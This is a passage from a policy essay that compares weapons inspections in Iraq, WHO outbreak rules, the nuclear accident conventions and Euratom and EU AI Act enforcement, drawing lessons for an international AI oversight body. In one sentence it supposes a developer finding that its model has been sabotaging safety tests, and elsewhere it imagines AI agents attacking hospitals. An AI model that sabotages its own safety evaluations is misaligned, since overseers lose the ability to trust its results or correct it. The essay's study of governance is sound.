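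The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, took on the rest. Under ordinary nuclear safeguards the IAEA needs a state's agreement to enter additional sites, but in Iraq the inspectors chose the sites themselves. Iraq still hid equipment from them, and in August 1991 the Security Council unanimously adopted the tougher *Resolution 707* (1991). In November 2002 the Council granted the strongest powers, in *Resolution 1441* (2002), to the IAEA and to UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

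| Power | Resolutions 687 and 707 (1991) | Resolution 1441 (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Any area, facility, record or vehicle, and flights anywhere in Iraq | The same, with presidential sites named explicitly |
| Interviews | Iraq must answer all questions fully and promptly | Private interviews with anyone, inside Iraq or abroad |
| Freezing a site | Iraq must stop moving or destroying weapons material | Inspectors can halt all ground and air movement around a site |
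| Seizure | Iraq hands over chemical, biological and nuclear items | Inspectors can also take documents out of the country and close factories |
| Destruction | UNSCOM disposes of chemical and biological weapons, and Iraq destroys its missiles under supervision | Inspectors can destroy any banned item at their sole discretion |

The inspectors had no troops. A few UN guards protected their offices, and Iraq provided the inspectors' escorts and security. If Iraqi officials blocked a gate, the inspectors could only report it to the Security Council, which had promised in Resolution 1441 to meet immediately after receiving such a report.

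Some of these rights were also hard to use. UNMOVIC had the right to interview any scientist in private, but scientists who feared the regime could decline. At first nobody agreed, according to UNMOVIC's *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003). UN News (2003) reported that scientists whom Iraq had not put forward wanted the interview taped or an Iraqi witness in the room. The inspectors had requested 54 private interviews and held 14 by the time they left, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. An AI inspectorate with the same right would face a milder version of this problem, since engineers who depend on a developer for their salaries and shares also have reasons to keep quiet.

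### One order from start to finish

In December 2002 Iraq declared two new missiles to the inspectors. Its own figures showed that both had flown further than 150 kilometres in tests. One of them, the Al Samoud 2, was already in service with the army.

Hans Blix, who had asked North Korea for a special inspection in 1993, now headed UNMOVIC. He told Iraq to stop missile test flights and called in experts nominated by China, France, Germany, Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Russia also nominated an expert, who could not attend. The panel met in New York on 10 and 11 February 2003 and had four computer simulations of the missiles' range, each by experts from a different country. It also learned that UNSCOM had told Iraq in 1994 not to build the missile's body wider than 600 millimetres, whereas the Al Samoud 2 was 760 millimetres wide.

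The experts concluded unanimously that the missile could exceed the limit. Iraq disagreed but did not have the authority to decide. Blix reported the finding to the Security Council on 14 February and could act on it without a vote. A week later he wrote to General Amir al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam Hussein, ordering Iraq to begin destroying the missiles by 1 March.

The *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter* (2003) is a good model of a precise order. Blix listed nine categories of items to be destroyed, including warheads, engines, guidance parts, production equipment, software and design documents. He let Iraq keep the launch vehicles once it had removed the launching mechanisms, but inspectors would tag the vehicles and monitor their use. He also let the factories stand, although the United States had wanted them destroyed, according to Dawn (2003).

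Although Resolution 1441 let inspectors destroy the missiles themselves, Blix told Iraq to destroy them "under UNMOVIC guidance and supervision", using methods UNMOVIC chose. He had only 84 inspectors in the country at the end of February, and the Iraqi army had the missiles, the bulldozers and the people who knew how to handle the fuel. The inspectors had more legal power than an AI body could expect, but they still relied on Iraq to carry out the order.

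Two days before the deadline, Iraq agreed "in principle" to destroy the missiles. UN News' *Iraq's promised missile destruction 'very significant, real disarmament'* reported that Blix's deputy, Demetrius Perricos, was in Baghdad to find out what that meant. On 1 March, twelve weeks after Iraq declared the missiles, Iraqi crews destroyed the first four at Al Taji, a military complex north of Baghdad, while inspectors watched.

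By 17 March Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to the IAEA's daily tally (2003). The inspectors left the next day, and the American-led invasion began on 19 March. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003), Blix gave a lower figure of 50 of the 75 missiles Iraq had declared deployed. The higher total probably includes missiles that were not deployed, such as the training missiles Iraq crushed in the first week. On either count, roughly a quarter to a third of the missiles survived, along with half the warheads and 98 per cent of the engines. A future government could have built new missiles around those engines, so Iraq was far from fully complying with the order.

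In the 1990s UNSCOM supervised the destruction of two large chambers for casting rocket motors. Iraq later rebuilt them, and Blix had them destroyed again. A developer could restore a deleted AI model from a saved copy much more easily than Iraq rebuilt the chambers, and inspectors would have no wreckage to examine as evidence of the deletion.

### Why Iraq obeyed

Blix gave the order to destroy the missiles, but it was effective because of a threat of force from the United States and Britain, which he did not control. While Iraqi crews were crushing the missiles, more than 200,000 American and British troops were gathering on Iraq's borders and in the Gulf. Iraq had let inspectors back in only after the United States threatened war in 2002.

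The Security Council had not decided what would follow a refusal. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said the Council would have to make a decision if Iraq kept the missiles, according to UN News' *Blix, UN monitoring board meet to discuss upcoming report on Iraq inspections* (2003). Its members had voted unanimously for Resolution 1441 but disagreed about what it allowed. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), France welcomed the removal of any automatic use of force, and Russia and China stressed that only the inspectors could report a violation. The American ambassador said nothing in the text stopped a country from acting to enforce UN resolutions. Four months later the United States and Britain invaded without another vote.

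Iraq gained very little by obeying. Britain's ambassador to the UN, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, reported that he had tried to discount Iraq's promise to destroy the missiles before other Council members saw it, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, a chapter of Britain's official inquiry into the war. Britain reasonably suspected that Iraq was giving up one weapon to protect others. But a government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has less reason to obey the next order.

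The sanctions had the same flaw. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraq's exports would end once Iraq had disarmed, but in 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that disarmament alone would not be enough. The Security Council had to agree to end the ban, so the United States could keep it in place with its veto. A treaty on AI would need to specify when an order ends and who has to confirm that it has ended, so that a developer who complies can restart its system.

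### When Iraq refused

In September 1991 inspectors searching a building in Baghdad found documents on Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and Iraqi officials confiscated one set. The next day the inspectors found more in another building and refused to hand them over, so Iraqi guards kept 44 inspectors in the car park for four days. The team slept in its vehicles and talked to journalists by satellite telephone. Iraq let them leave with the papers after the Security Council backed them and the two sides agreed to make a joint inventory. Refusing to give up the documents was worthwhile, because they helped show how far the bomb programme had gone. But the inspectors could not have forced their way out, and much of the pressure on Iraq to release them came from publicity and the recent war.

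By 1997 Council members disagreed about how hard to press Iraq. In June the Council condemned Iraq's repeated refusals of access. In October it condemned them again and threatened to restrict Iraqi officials' travel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November, then let them return a week later after Russia intervened.

The hardest dispute concerned eight "presidential sites", large compounds with palaces, offices and guest houses. Iraq argued that searching them violated its sovereignty and dignity. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq moved documents into them when inspectors approached. In February 1998, with American forces preparing to strike, Annan flew to Baghdad and agreed to special procedures under which diplomats would accompany the inspectors. This preserved the right of access, but by the time the visits took place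 that spring, Iraq had cleared the sites of documents and computers, and the delay had made access much less useful. The Council abolished the special procedures in 2002 through Resolution 1441.

Iraq ended nearly all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998. It backed down two weeks later, with American bombers already on their way. In mid-December UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing his staff, and he withdrew them on the advice of the American mission to the UN. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for three days, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) recounts. Iraq did not expel the inspectors that December, although people often claim it did. But it refused to take them back, and nobody inspected its weapons sites for almost four years.

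Force and the threat of it had mixed results. Threats regained access for inspectors in November 1998 and again in 2002. Air strikes in January 1993 led Iraq to drop its ban on UNSCOM's flights. The bombing of December 1998 damaged some military buildings, but Iraq then kept UN inspectors out of the country.

### Spies among the inspectors

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. This gave the commission weapons experts whom the UN could not easily have hired, and it also gave intelligence agencies a way into Iraq.

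UNSCOM eavesdropped on the security services that hid Iraq's weapons documents because inspectors could learn from their radio traffic where the documents were going. The same services guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were also useful to anyone who wanted to find or overthrow him. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on the Iraqi military, partly without the commission's knowledge. Iraq had made such accusations for years, and many governments had dismissed them as an excuse.

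The scandal helped end UNSCOM, which the Security Council replaced with UNMOVIC in December 1999. Most of UNMOVIC's staff would be UN employees. As the United Nations (2000) noted in UNMOVIC's organisational plan, Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN employees to seek or take instructions from any government. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the work, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. A British minister told the UK Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to inform the British government when it hired British nationals.

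These rules removed the most obvious conflict of loyalty but left UNMOVIC dependent on governments for information. About a dozen countries gave it intelligence, and the United States flew U-2 spy planes for it. UNMOVIC needed this help because inspectors with no advance information have to search an entire country.

Both problems would be worse for an AI inspectorate. Few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and most of those people work for developers or for governments that want their own country's developers to win. A rival's employee could learn far more from a week in an AI laboratory than an American officer could from an Iraqi factory. Hiring inspectors directly, as UNMOVIC did, would help, but the body would also have to bar them from joining a developer for some time after they left.

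### What the inspections had achieved

After the invasion, the United States sent its own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. They found no stocks and no revived programmes, though they did not rule out small quantities, as UNMOVIC (2004) noted. American troops later found about 5,000 old chemical shells and warheads, all made before 1991 and many corroded. The inspectors had missed some of these, but nothing that amounted to an active programme.

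The inspectors' results look much better now than they did in early 2003, as Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, told RFE/RL. It is harder to say how much of Iraq's disarmament was due to them. Blix told the Council that Iraq had declared nearly all the weapons destroyed under UNSCOM, and that most of this destruction was over by 1994. Iraq secretly got rid of much of the rest in 1991. It might not have done so without inspectors on the way, but defeat and sanctions also gave it reasons to.

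UNSCOM's best detective work was on biological weapons. Iraq denied having had a programme until the commission exposed it in 1995. The right to go anywhere had made the programme difficult to hide, but inspectors still took four years to expose it.

Access also could not prove that the weapons were gone. Iraq had destroyed many of them without witnesses or good records, so it could not account for them later. In early 2003 it dug up the remains of bombs that it said it had filled with biological agents and buried in 1991. The inspectors could count the bomb casings but not determine how much agent Iraq had made. Blix warned the Council against concluding that weapons existed merely because nobody could account for them. The governments that went to war had drawn that conclusion. An AI developer that deleted a dangerous model without a witness could likewise be unable to prove that no copy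 remained.

### Why the model does not transfer to AI

The Council could impose these terms because Iraq had just lost a war and could not sell its oil freely, and no permanent member was willing to veto them. A binding decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States). Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain on its own dispute when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. Either country could therefore veto an order to open one of its own data centres to inspectors.

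Even against Iraq, the permanent members struggled to agree. Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999) reported that the vote creating UNMOVIC was 11 to 0, with China, France and Russia among the four abstentions. Any of the three could have vetoed it. Iraq saw how little support the new body had and kept it out for nearly three years.

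Removing the veto would not solve the problem, because nobody could mass troops on the American or Chinese border to enforce an inspection. The Council could more plausibly impose the terms it set for Iraq on a weaker state that hosted a rogue developer or a large data centre, if no permanent member vetoed it. That might be useful in an emergency, but as a general system it would subject small countries to orders that the countries with the most powerful AI could ignore, and small countries would have good reason to object.

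Private ownership adds another difficulty. The Al Samoud 2 missiles belonged to the Iraqi state, so one letter to a general was enough to get Iraq to start bulldozing them. Iraq was much slower to bind anyone outside the government. A monitoring plan that the Council approved in 1991 required it to pass laws banning private work on banned weapons, but it issued a decree only on 14 February 2003, after repeated requests. UNMOVIC was still asking what the decree meant when the war began.

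## Health and nuclear emergencies: international response without command

Weapons inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere and order the destruction of any banned item they found. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has no such powers, although an epidemic can kill far more people than Iraq's missiles could. Its experts can enter a country only if the government agrees, and its advice is not binding. The IAEA has a similar role after a nuclear accident, passing on warnings and arranging help. An AI incident-response body would probably start with powers like these, because governments accept them more readily than foreign inspections.

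### What WHO may do in an outbreak

The International Health Regulations are the main international law on disease outbreaks and bind nearly every country. WHO's members rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS. Each state must now keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and must report any event on its territory that might become an international emergency.

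WHO can also use information that no government has sent it, such as press reports or messages from doctors, but it must ask the state concerned to verify the information before acting on it. The time limits below come from WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which reprints the amended rules.

| Step | Time limit | If the state does not cooperate |
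|---|---|---|
| The state notifies WHO of a possible emergency | 24 hours after assessing the event | WHO can rely on other sources |
| The state answers a request to verify a report | 24 hours for a first reply and the information it has | WHO can only ask again |
| WHO offers to help assess the risk | None | If the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states |
| WHO and the state discuss whether there is an emergency | 48 hours | The Director-General decides |

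The first deadline runs from when officials assess the event, so a government can delay its duty to report by delaying the assessment.

The last row shows WHO's strongest power. If the state disagrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and then makes the final decision, which the state cannot veto. At the IAEA, by contrast, the governments on the Board decide, and they waited more than a year before reporting Iran to the Security Council.

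After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless he extends them. WHO can send a team of experts only if the state requests one or accepts an offer.

A declaration can still have legal effects if others have agreed in advance to act on it. In 2009 several governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared an influenza pandemic. AI developers could sign similar contracts, promising to preserve their logs or cut their agents' network access once an international body declared an emergency. The body would not need authority to give developers orders, but someone would have to persuade them to sign.

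### The 2024 amendments and the American rejection

The World Health Assembly, where all WHO's members vote, amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Declaring one gives the Director-General no extra power over governments. Each state must also name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The amendments changed information sharing only slightly, replacing "may" with "should" in the provision for WHO to tell other states what it knows when a state declines help.

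The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries, and a year later for four that had rejected an earlier set. They do not bind the United States, which had helped to start the process. *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) says that the country first proposed revisions with forty other members and then endorsed the result. One US proposal, from January 2022, would have given a state 48 hours to accept WHO's help before WHO had to share its information, but the final text has no such deadline.

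On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline for objections, the Trump administration rejected the amendments. The health department's announcement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the amendments would let WHO "order global lockdowns". Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also warned of "unwarranted interference" with the country's right to make health policy, according to RTHK's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* (2025). They have since announced the end of American membership of WHO in *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*.

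The claim about lockdowns is false, because the amended text still defines WHO's recommendations as advice. Kennedy made a better argument in a video, conceding that many of the amendments were non-binding but saying that countries would find them hard to resist. Ayelet Berman, an expert on global health law, partly agreed, telling FactCheck.org for *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) that a government ignoring WHO's advice could face international scrutiny and a political backlash. But many governments have ignored it and suffered little. During COVID-19, several closed their borders completely, which WHO had not recommended.

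### COVID-19: the first month

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, posted a notice on its website about cases of pneumonia with an unknown cause. WHO's office in China found the notice itself, as the Chinese government had not notified WHO. WHO asked for information on 1 January 2020 and again the next day. China, which had 24 hours to reply under the Regulations, told WHO about 44 patients on 3 January.

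Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by early January, but the government did not release it. A team in Shanghai published the genome on 11 January without official permission, which allowed laboratories abroad to start designing tests and vaccines. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited to declare one. He flew to Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping, then declared the emergency on 30 January, a month after the notice in Wuhan. He advised against restricting travel and trade, but many countries soon restricted both.

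With more power over China, WHO might have obtained the genome and the evidence of human-to-human transmission sooner. That power would not have prevented the final week of delay, because Tedros could have declared an emergency on 23 January without China's agreement. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO concluded in 2021 that he should have been able to declare one by 22 January. WHO also had no means of making governments act on the declaration, and the panel found that many did very little in February.

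### The missions to Wuhan

WHO staff based in the region visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January 2020. A larger mission of Chinese and international experts toured China in mid-February, and a few members went to Wuhan briefly near the end. Neither visit was an investigation of where the virus came from.

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, to help identify the source of the virus that causes COVID-19. Some of the international experts chosen for the mission had already left home when Tedros complained that China had not finished approving their entry. The team reached Wuhan on 14 January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases. They spent two weeks in quarantine, then less than two weeks visiting hospitals, laboratories and the market where many early patients had worked or shopped.

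The team asked for the anonymised individual records of 174 people known to have fallen ill in December 2019, which could have shown what the earliest patients had in common. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said that China gave them only a summary. Chinese officials cited privacy law. Seventeen Chinese and 17 international experts wrote the mission's report jointly, so people who answered to the Chinese government had to agree to the wording of its conclusions. When the report appeared in March 2021, Tedros said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the theory of a laboratory leak needed more study.

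China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not handed over hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on safety at the laboratories. The group thought the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak.

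As FactCheck.org's article notes, WHO could not force China to give better or faster information, and it still can't under the amended Regulations. The independent panel had recommended giving WHO the right to visit outbreak sites at short notice, with standing visas for its experts, and to publish information without a government's approval. Governments adopted neither the right of access nor a general right to publish.

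An AI incident could follow the same course. Investigators who reached a developer a year after a serious failure, and saw summaries instead of logs, would have little chance of finding the cause. The developer could also cite privacy as grounds for withholding the logs, sometimes with good reason, since they contain its customers' conversations.

### A clause against giving orders

COVID-19 also led governments to negotiate a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. Under Article 22(2), nothing in the agreement gives WHO's staff or its Director-General "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies (World and Japan Database, 2025). They also may not require countries to take specific actions, such as imposing travel bans, compulsory vaccination or lockdowns.

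Those examples match the fears that surrounded the talks. The O'Neill Institute's *Sovereignty Implications of a Pandemic Instrument* (2022) records that some participants at the first public hearings wanted a purely advisory text, so that countries could keep their own policies. Opponents claimed that WHO would lock people down or force them to be vaccinated. The Irish news site Gript reported that WHO publicized the clause prominently before the agreement was final.

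WHO had no power of this kind for the clause to take away. Tedros told reporters in July 2025 that WHO has no authority to tell countries what to do and does not seek any. The clause's value was therefore political, and it is hard to tell how much it achieved. In committee, 124 countries voted for the agreement and none against, with 11 abstentions, but nobody knows how many votes depended on the clause. It did not calm the American administration, which made its claim about lockdowns two months later, although that claim concerned the other set of rules.

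Lawrence Gostin, who helped draft the amendments to the Regulations, accused Kennedy of inconsistency for attacking WHO's failure to enforce its rules against China while objecting to any power of enforcement. But a country could consistently hold a position close to Kennedy's, wanting WHO to have a firm right to information about outbreaks and no say over lockdowns. WHO lacked that right in Wuhan, and the campaign against the agreement was about control over lockdowns. Article 22(2) is broad enough to exclude both powers, because an order to open a laboratory or hand over records would also require a country to take a specific action.

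An AI treaty that copied the clause word for word would prevent the body from ordering anyone to admit investigators or shut down a model. If governments mainly fear losing control over their own industry and laws, a narrower version could reassure them. That version could deny the body any power over national AI policy but let it demand the logs of an incident that had harmed people in another country.

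The clause limits WHO's officials but does not release countries from their promises to each other. However, the agreement has few ways to enforce those promises. A committee may make non-binding recommendations and must work in a "non-punitive" way, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. Companies may end up with firmer duties than governments, because the agreement provides for contracts under which vaccine makers that join a system for sharing pathogens would offer WHO up to a fifth of their output in a pandemic emergency.

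That system is why the agreement is not in force. According to WHO (2025), countries cannot sign it until the Assembly has adopted an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make from them. Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, they promised to finish by May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that the ninth round of talks had just ended and that three more would follow between January and March. Once the annex is adopted, the agreement still needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. If a pandemic comes first, countries have agreed only to encourage one another to apply the agreement voluntarily.

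### The nuclear accident conventions of 1986

Governments moved much faster after the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. In September, five months after the accident, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. Wilkinson and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of a crisis that made agreement possible, and they treat COVID-19 as a cautionary tale. One reason for the difference may be that the 1986 conventions required so little of governments.

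The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply any information that could help them limit the harm. The duty covers privately owned plants, so a government cannot excuse its silence by saying it did not own the reactor. An AI convention would likewise need to cover accidents at private companies.

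The duty has three weaknesses. "Forthwith" sets no specific deadline, the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether it matters abroad, and a government that fails to report it faces no penalty.

Under the second treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, a state that wants help can ask other members or the IAEA, and must describe what it needs. Those it asks must promptly decide whether they can help, but they may decline. Article 3 gives the requesting state "overall direction, control, co-ordination and supervision" of the help on its own territory. The state that sends a team names a leader, who keeps immediate charge of the team's people and equipment and works with the local authorities.

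A government that asks for help in a health or nuclear emergency directs the foreign responders itself, whereas in peacekeeping an international commander directs the troops. That gives it less to fear from asking for help. Brazil asked the IAEA for help in 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine containing caesium, which killed four people. Foreign doctors and radiation specialists could assist without anyone questioning who was in charge.

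Article 3 would suit only the part of an AI emergency response that takes place in a country that has asked for help. In the hypothetical attack by AI agents, country B could invite foreign engineers to help clean its hospitals' computers and tell them which hospital to start with. The article would not help with the agents themselves, which run on servers in country A, unless A also asked for help.

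### Do governments tell more to a body that cannot command them?

WHO and the IAEA arguably learn of emergencies early because they cannot give orders. A government that reports an outbreak already risks losing trade and tourism. If its report could also bring foreign officials with the power to close its factories, it would have another reason to wait. The Regulations even require WHO to withhold much of a state's report from other states at first, unless WHO has declared an emergency or certain other conditions apply. A developer with a malfunctioning model would have a similar reason to wait if a report could lead to an order to switch off its main product.

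Nobody has tested this argument against an international health agency that could command states, because none exists. COVID-19 counts against the argument's strongest version, since China withheld information from the WHO even though the WHO had no power over it. Officials in Wuhan feared their superiors, and the government probably also feared blame.

South Africa's experience shows a different problem, which is that a country can suffer for reporting an outbreak promptly. Its scientists reported the Omicron variant to WHO on 24 November 2021, within days of finding it. Other countries began banning flights from southern Africa the next day, and kept imposing bans after WHO advised against them. WHO could not protect South Africa because its recommendations did not bind those countries. If WHO had been able to command them, South Africa would have had less to lose by being open. An AI body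 could offer some of that protection by treaty. For example, members could promise not to ban a developer's products merely because it reported an incident promptly.

A body that depends on goodwill may also hesitate to criticise. In January 2020 WHO publicly praised China's openness, but in recordings of its internal meetings, officials complained that China was giving them very little information. The Associated Press published extracts that June. The officials' defenders can say that public criticism would have lost them even that. An agency without command can still embarrass a government, though, if its head is willing to risk the relationship. In 2003 Gro Harlem Brundtland, then head of WHO, openly criticised China over SARS. That April, under pressure at home and abroad, China dismissed its health minister and admitted to almost ten times as many cases in Beijing as before.

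The case against relying on goodwill is strongest when a government denies everything. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they had had an accident, and none said yes. French and German scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia runs a large nuclear reprocessing plant called Mayak. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and the IAEA had no right to go there and check. Because the amounts reaching Europe were harmless, Russia could also have argued that the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did not require it to tell anyone.

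Outsiders at least knew that something had happened, because ruthenium drifts across borders and a virus reaches foreign hospitals. Some AI failures, such as the attacks on hospitals in country B, would leave similar traces. Others might leave no trace outside the company, as when a developer finds that its model has been sabotaging safety tests. A response body with no right to information would learn of this only if the developer or its government chose to report it. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has the same limit.

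## The European Union: binding orders given directly to companies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand information directly from an AI developer, set a deadline and fine the developer for a false answer. WHO, by contrast, had to ask the Chinese government for records from Wuhan and could do little when it got a summary instead.

### Why companies have to obey

The EU's 27 member states have agreed by treaty that some EU laws apply in all of them without a national implementing law. Under those laws, the Commission can issue a decision that directly binds a named company. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, whose rulings national courts must follow.

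The highest of these courts, the Court of Justice, established much of this system in the 1960s. In 1963 it ruled that a Dutch transport firm, Van Gend en Loos, could rely on the EU's founding treaty to contest an import duty. The next year it ruled that national law could not override the treaty. Germany accepted the legal force of Commission decisions when it joined, so a German company cannot normally escape one the way Texas escaped the international ruling on José Medellín.

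However, member states kept control of their police and bailiffs, so the Commission needs national authorities to force open a door or seize a bank account. Those authorities have a legal duty to help.

### Euratom's inspectors

The oldest of these powers still in use comes from the Euratom treaty of 1957, which made the Commission responsible for checking that nobody in the member states diverts nuclear material from its declared use. The Commission's inspectors work alongside those of the IAEA but have stronger rights.

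Article 81 gives the Commission's inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to see. The Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but it doesn't need the state's consent. National officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them.

If someone blocks an inspection, the Commission applies to the president of the Court of Justice for an order to enforce it, and the president must decide within three days. Where delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The state must then ensure that the inspectors get access. An AI inspectorate would need a similar emergency procedure, because a developer could delete its logs in much less than three days.

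These powers do not extend to material meant for defence, so France's nuclear weapons lie outside them.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Commission, which can act against the state or the company. Article 82 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) lets the Commission order the state to end the breach by a deadline and, if the state fails to do so, take the state directly to the Court of Justice. The Commission used Article 82 against Britain in 2004 over an old storage pond at Sellafield, where radiation and murky water had kept inspectors from checking the nuclear material.

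Article 83 lets the Commission punish the company itself. It lists four sanctions in order of severity:

1. a warning;
2. the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help;
3. up to four months under the administration of a person or board chosen jointly by the Commission and the state with jurisdiction over the company;
4. the loss of some or all of its nuclear material.

The list contains no fines. For breaches that Article 83 does not cover, the Commission must call on the state to punish the company.

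### The uranium that left Lingen by mistake

Advanced Nuclear Fuels ran a fuel factory with about 200 employees at Lingen in north-western Germany. Its American parent company in Richland, Washington, sent it uranium, and the factory sent back the empty containers. The factory had received more than 350 consignments since 1979 without an error of this kind.

On 8 May 1990 workers took a box of uranium out of a container and left the pallet it had stood on near the storage area for empty containers. Three boxes holding about 147 kg of material enriched to between 2.7 and 3.95 per cent were still inside. Three days later another employee noticed the radiation labels, assumed the containers were empty and replaced the labels with ones marked "empty". The boxes travelled by lorry to Luxembourg and by cargo plane to Seattle. Staff at Richland found the uranium during a routine radiation check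 on 15 May, and the Lingen company told the Commission the next day.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* accepted that the company had exported the uranium by accident. Nobody had stolen anything, and both sides later agreed that there had been no radiation risk. But the company had failed to notify the Commission in advance, record the movement or notice that the uranium was gone. The Commission considered a warning too mild and put the company under administration for four months.

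The German government's role was to agree on the administrators, which it did by letter on 15 August. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* named Etienne Van der Stricht and two deputies, who started the next day, 97 days after the company reported its mistake. Germany had no formal veto over the sanction but could have delayed it by rejecting every name.

The administrators could enter any office, read any document and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff. They could use these powers only for safeguards, which meant checking the company's internal rules, changing them where necessary and making sure employees followed them. The company kept running the rest of its business and kept its legal responsibilities. For four months, outsiders had something like operational control over the factory's safeguards work, while its employees kept physical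 control of the uranium.

### What the court did

The company asked the Court of Justice on 6 October to annul both decisions. Challenges to Commission decisions do not usually suspend them, but Article 83 makes an exception for sanctions imposed under it. In November, the Commission therefore had to ask the court to enforce the administration at once.

The company told the court that it had already tightened its checks, and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead of administrators. It did not object to the administrators finishing their term. According to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), the judges also took into account that outsiders had discovered the error. The judges ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the four-month term ended. A company that opposed the administrators could have used the appeal to keep them out for 62 of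 their 122 days.

The final ruling came more than two years after the administrators had left. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (1993) addressed the company's claims that the Commission could punish only a continuing breach and that the sanction was disproportionate. The Court appears to have upheld the Commission's decision against both claims.

Lingen also seems to be the only company that the Commission has put under administration. The Commission has brought few other cases under Article 83. One, in 1992, concerned the UK Atomic Energy Authority's site at Dounreay in Scotland, according to the legal database Lexaris.

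Putting a company under administration would suit some AI failures better than a fine. If a developer kept running unsafe tests because nobody checked its engineers' work, an administrator could change the procedure and watch the engineers follow it. But Advanced Nuclear Fuels cooperated, and its factory was in a member state whose government agreed on the administrators. A laboratory in San Francisco is outside the EU, so the Commission could not put administrators there on the same terms.

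### The AI Act's sequence of powers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and extra duties on those whose models could cause large-scale harm. It calls this danger "systemic risk" and presumes it when a model was trained using more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact.

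On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office deals with general-purpose models itself, while national authorities handle most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

| Provision | What the Commission may demand | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documents and any other information needed to check compliance | Whenever it assesses a developer's compliance |
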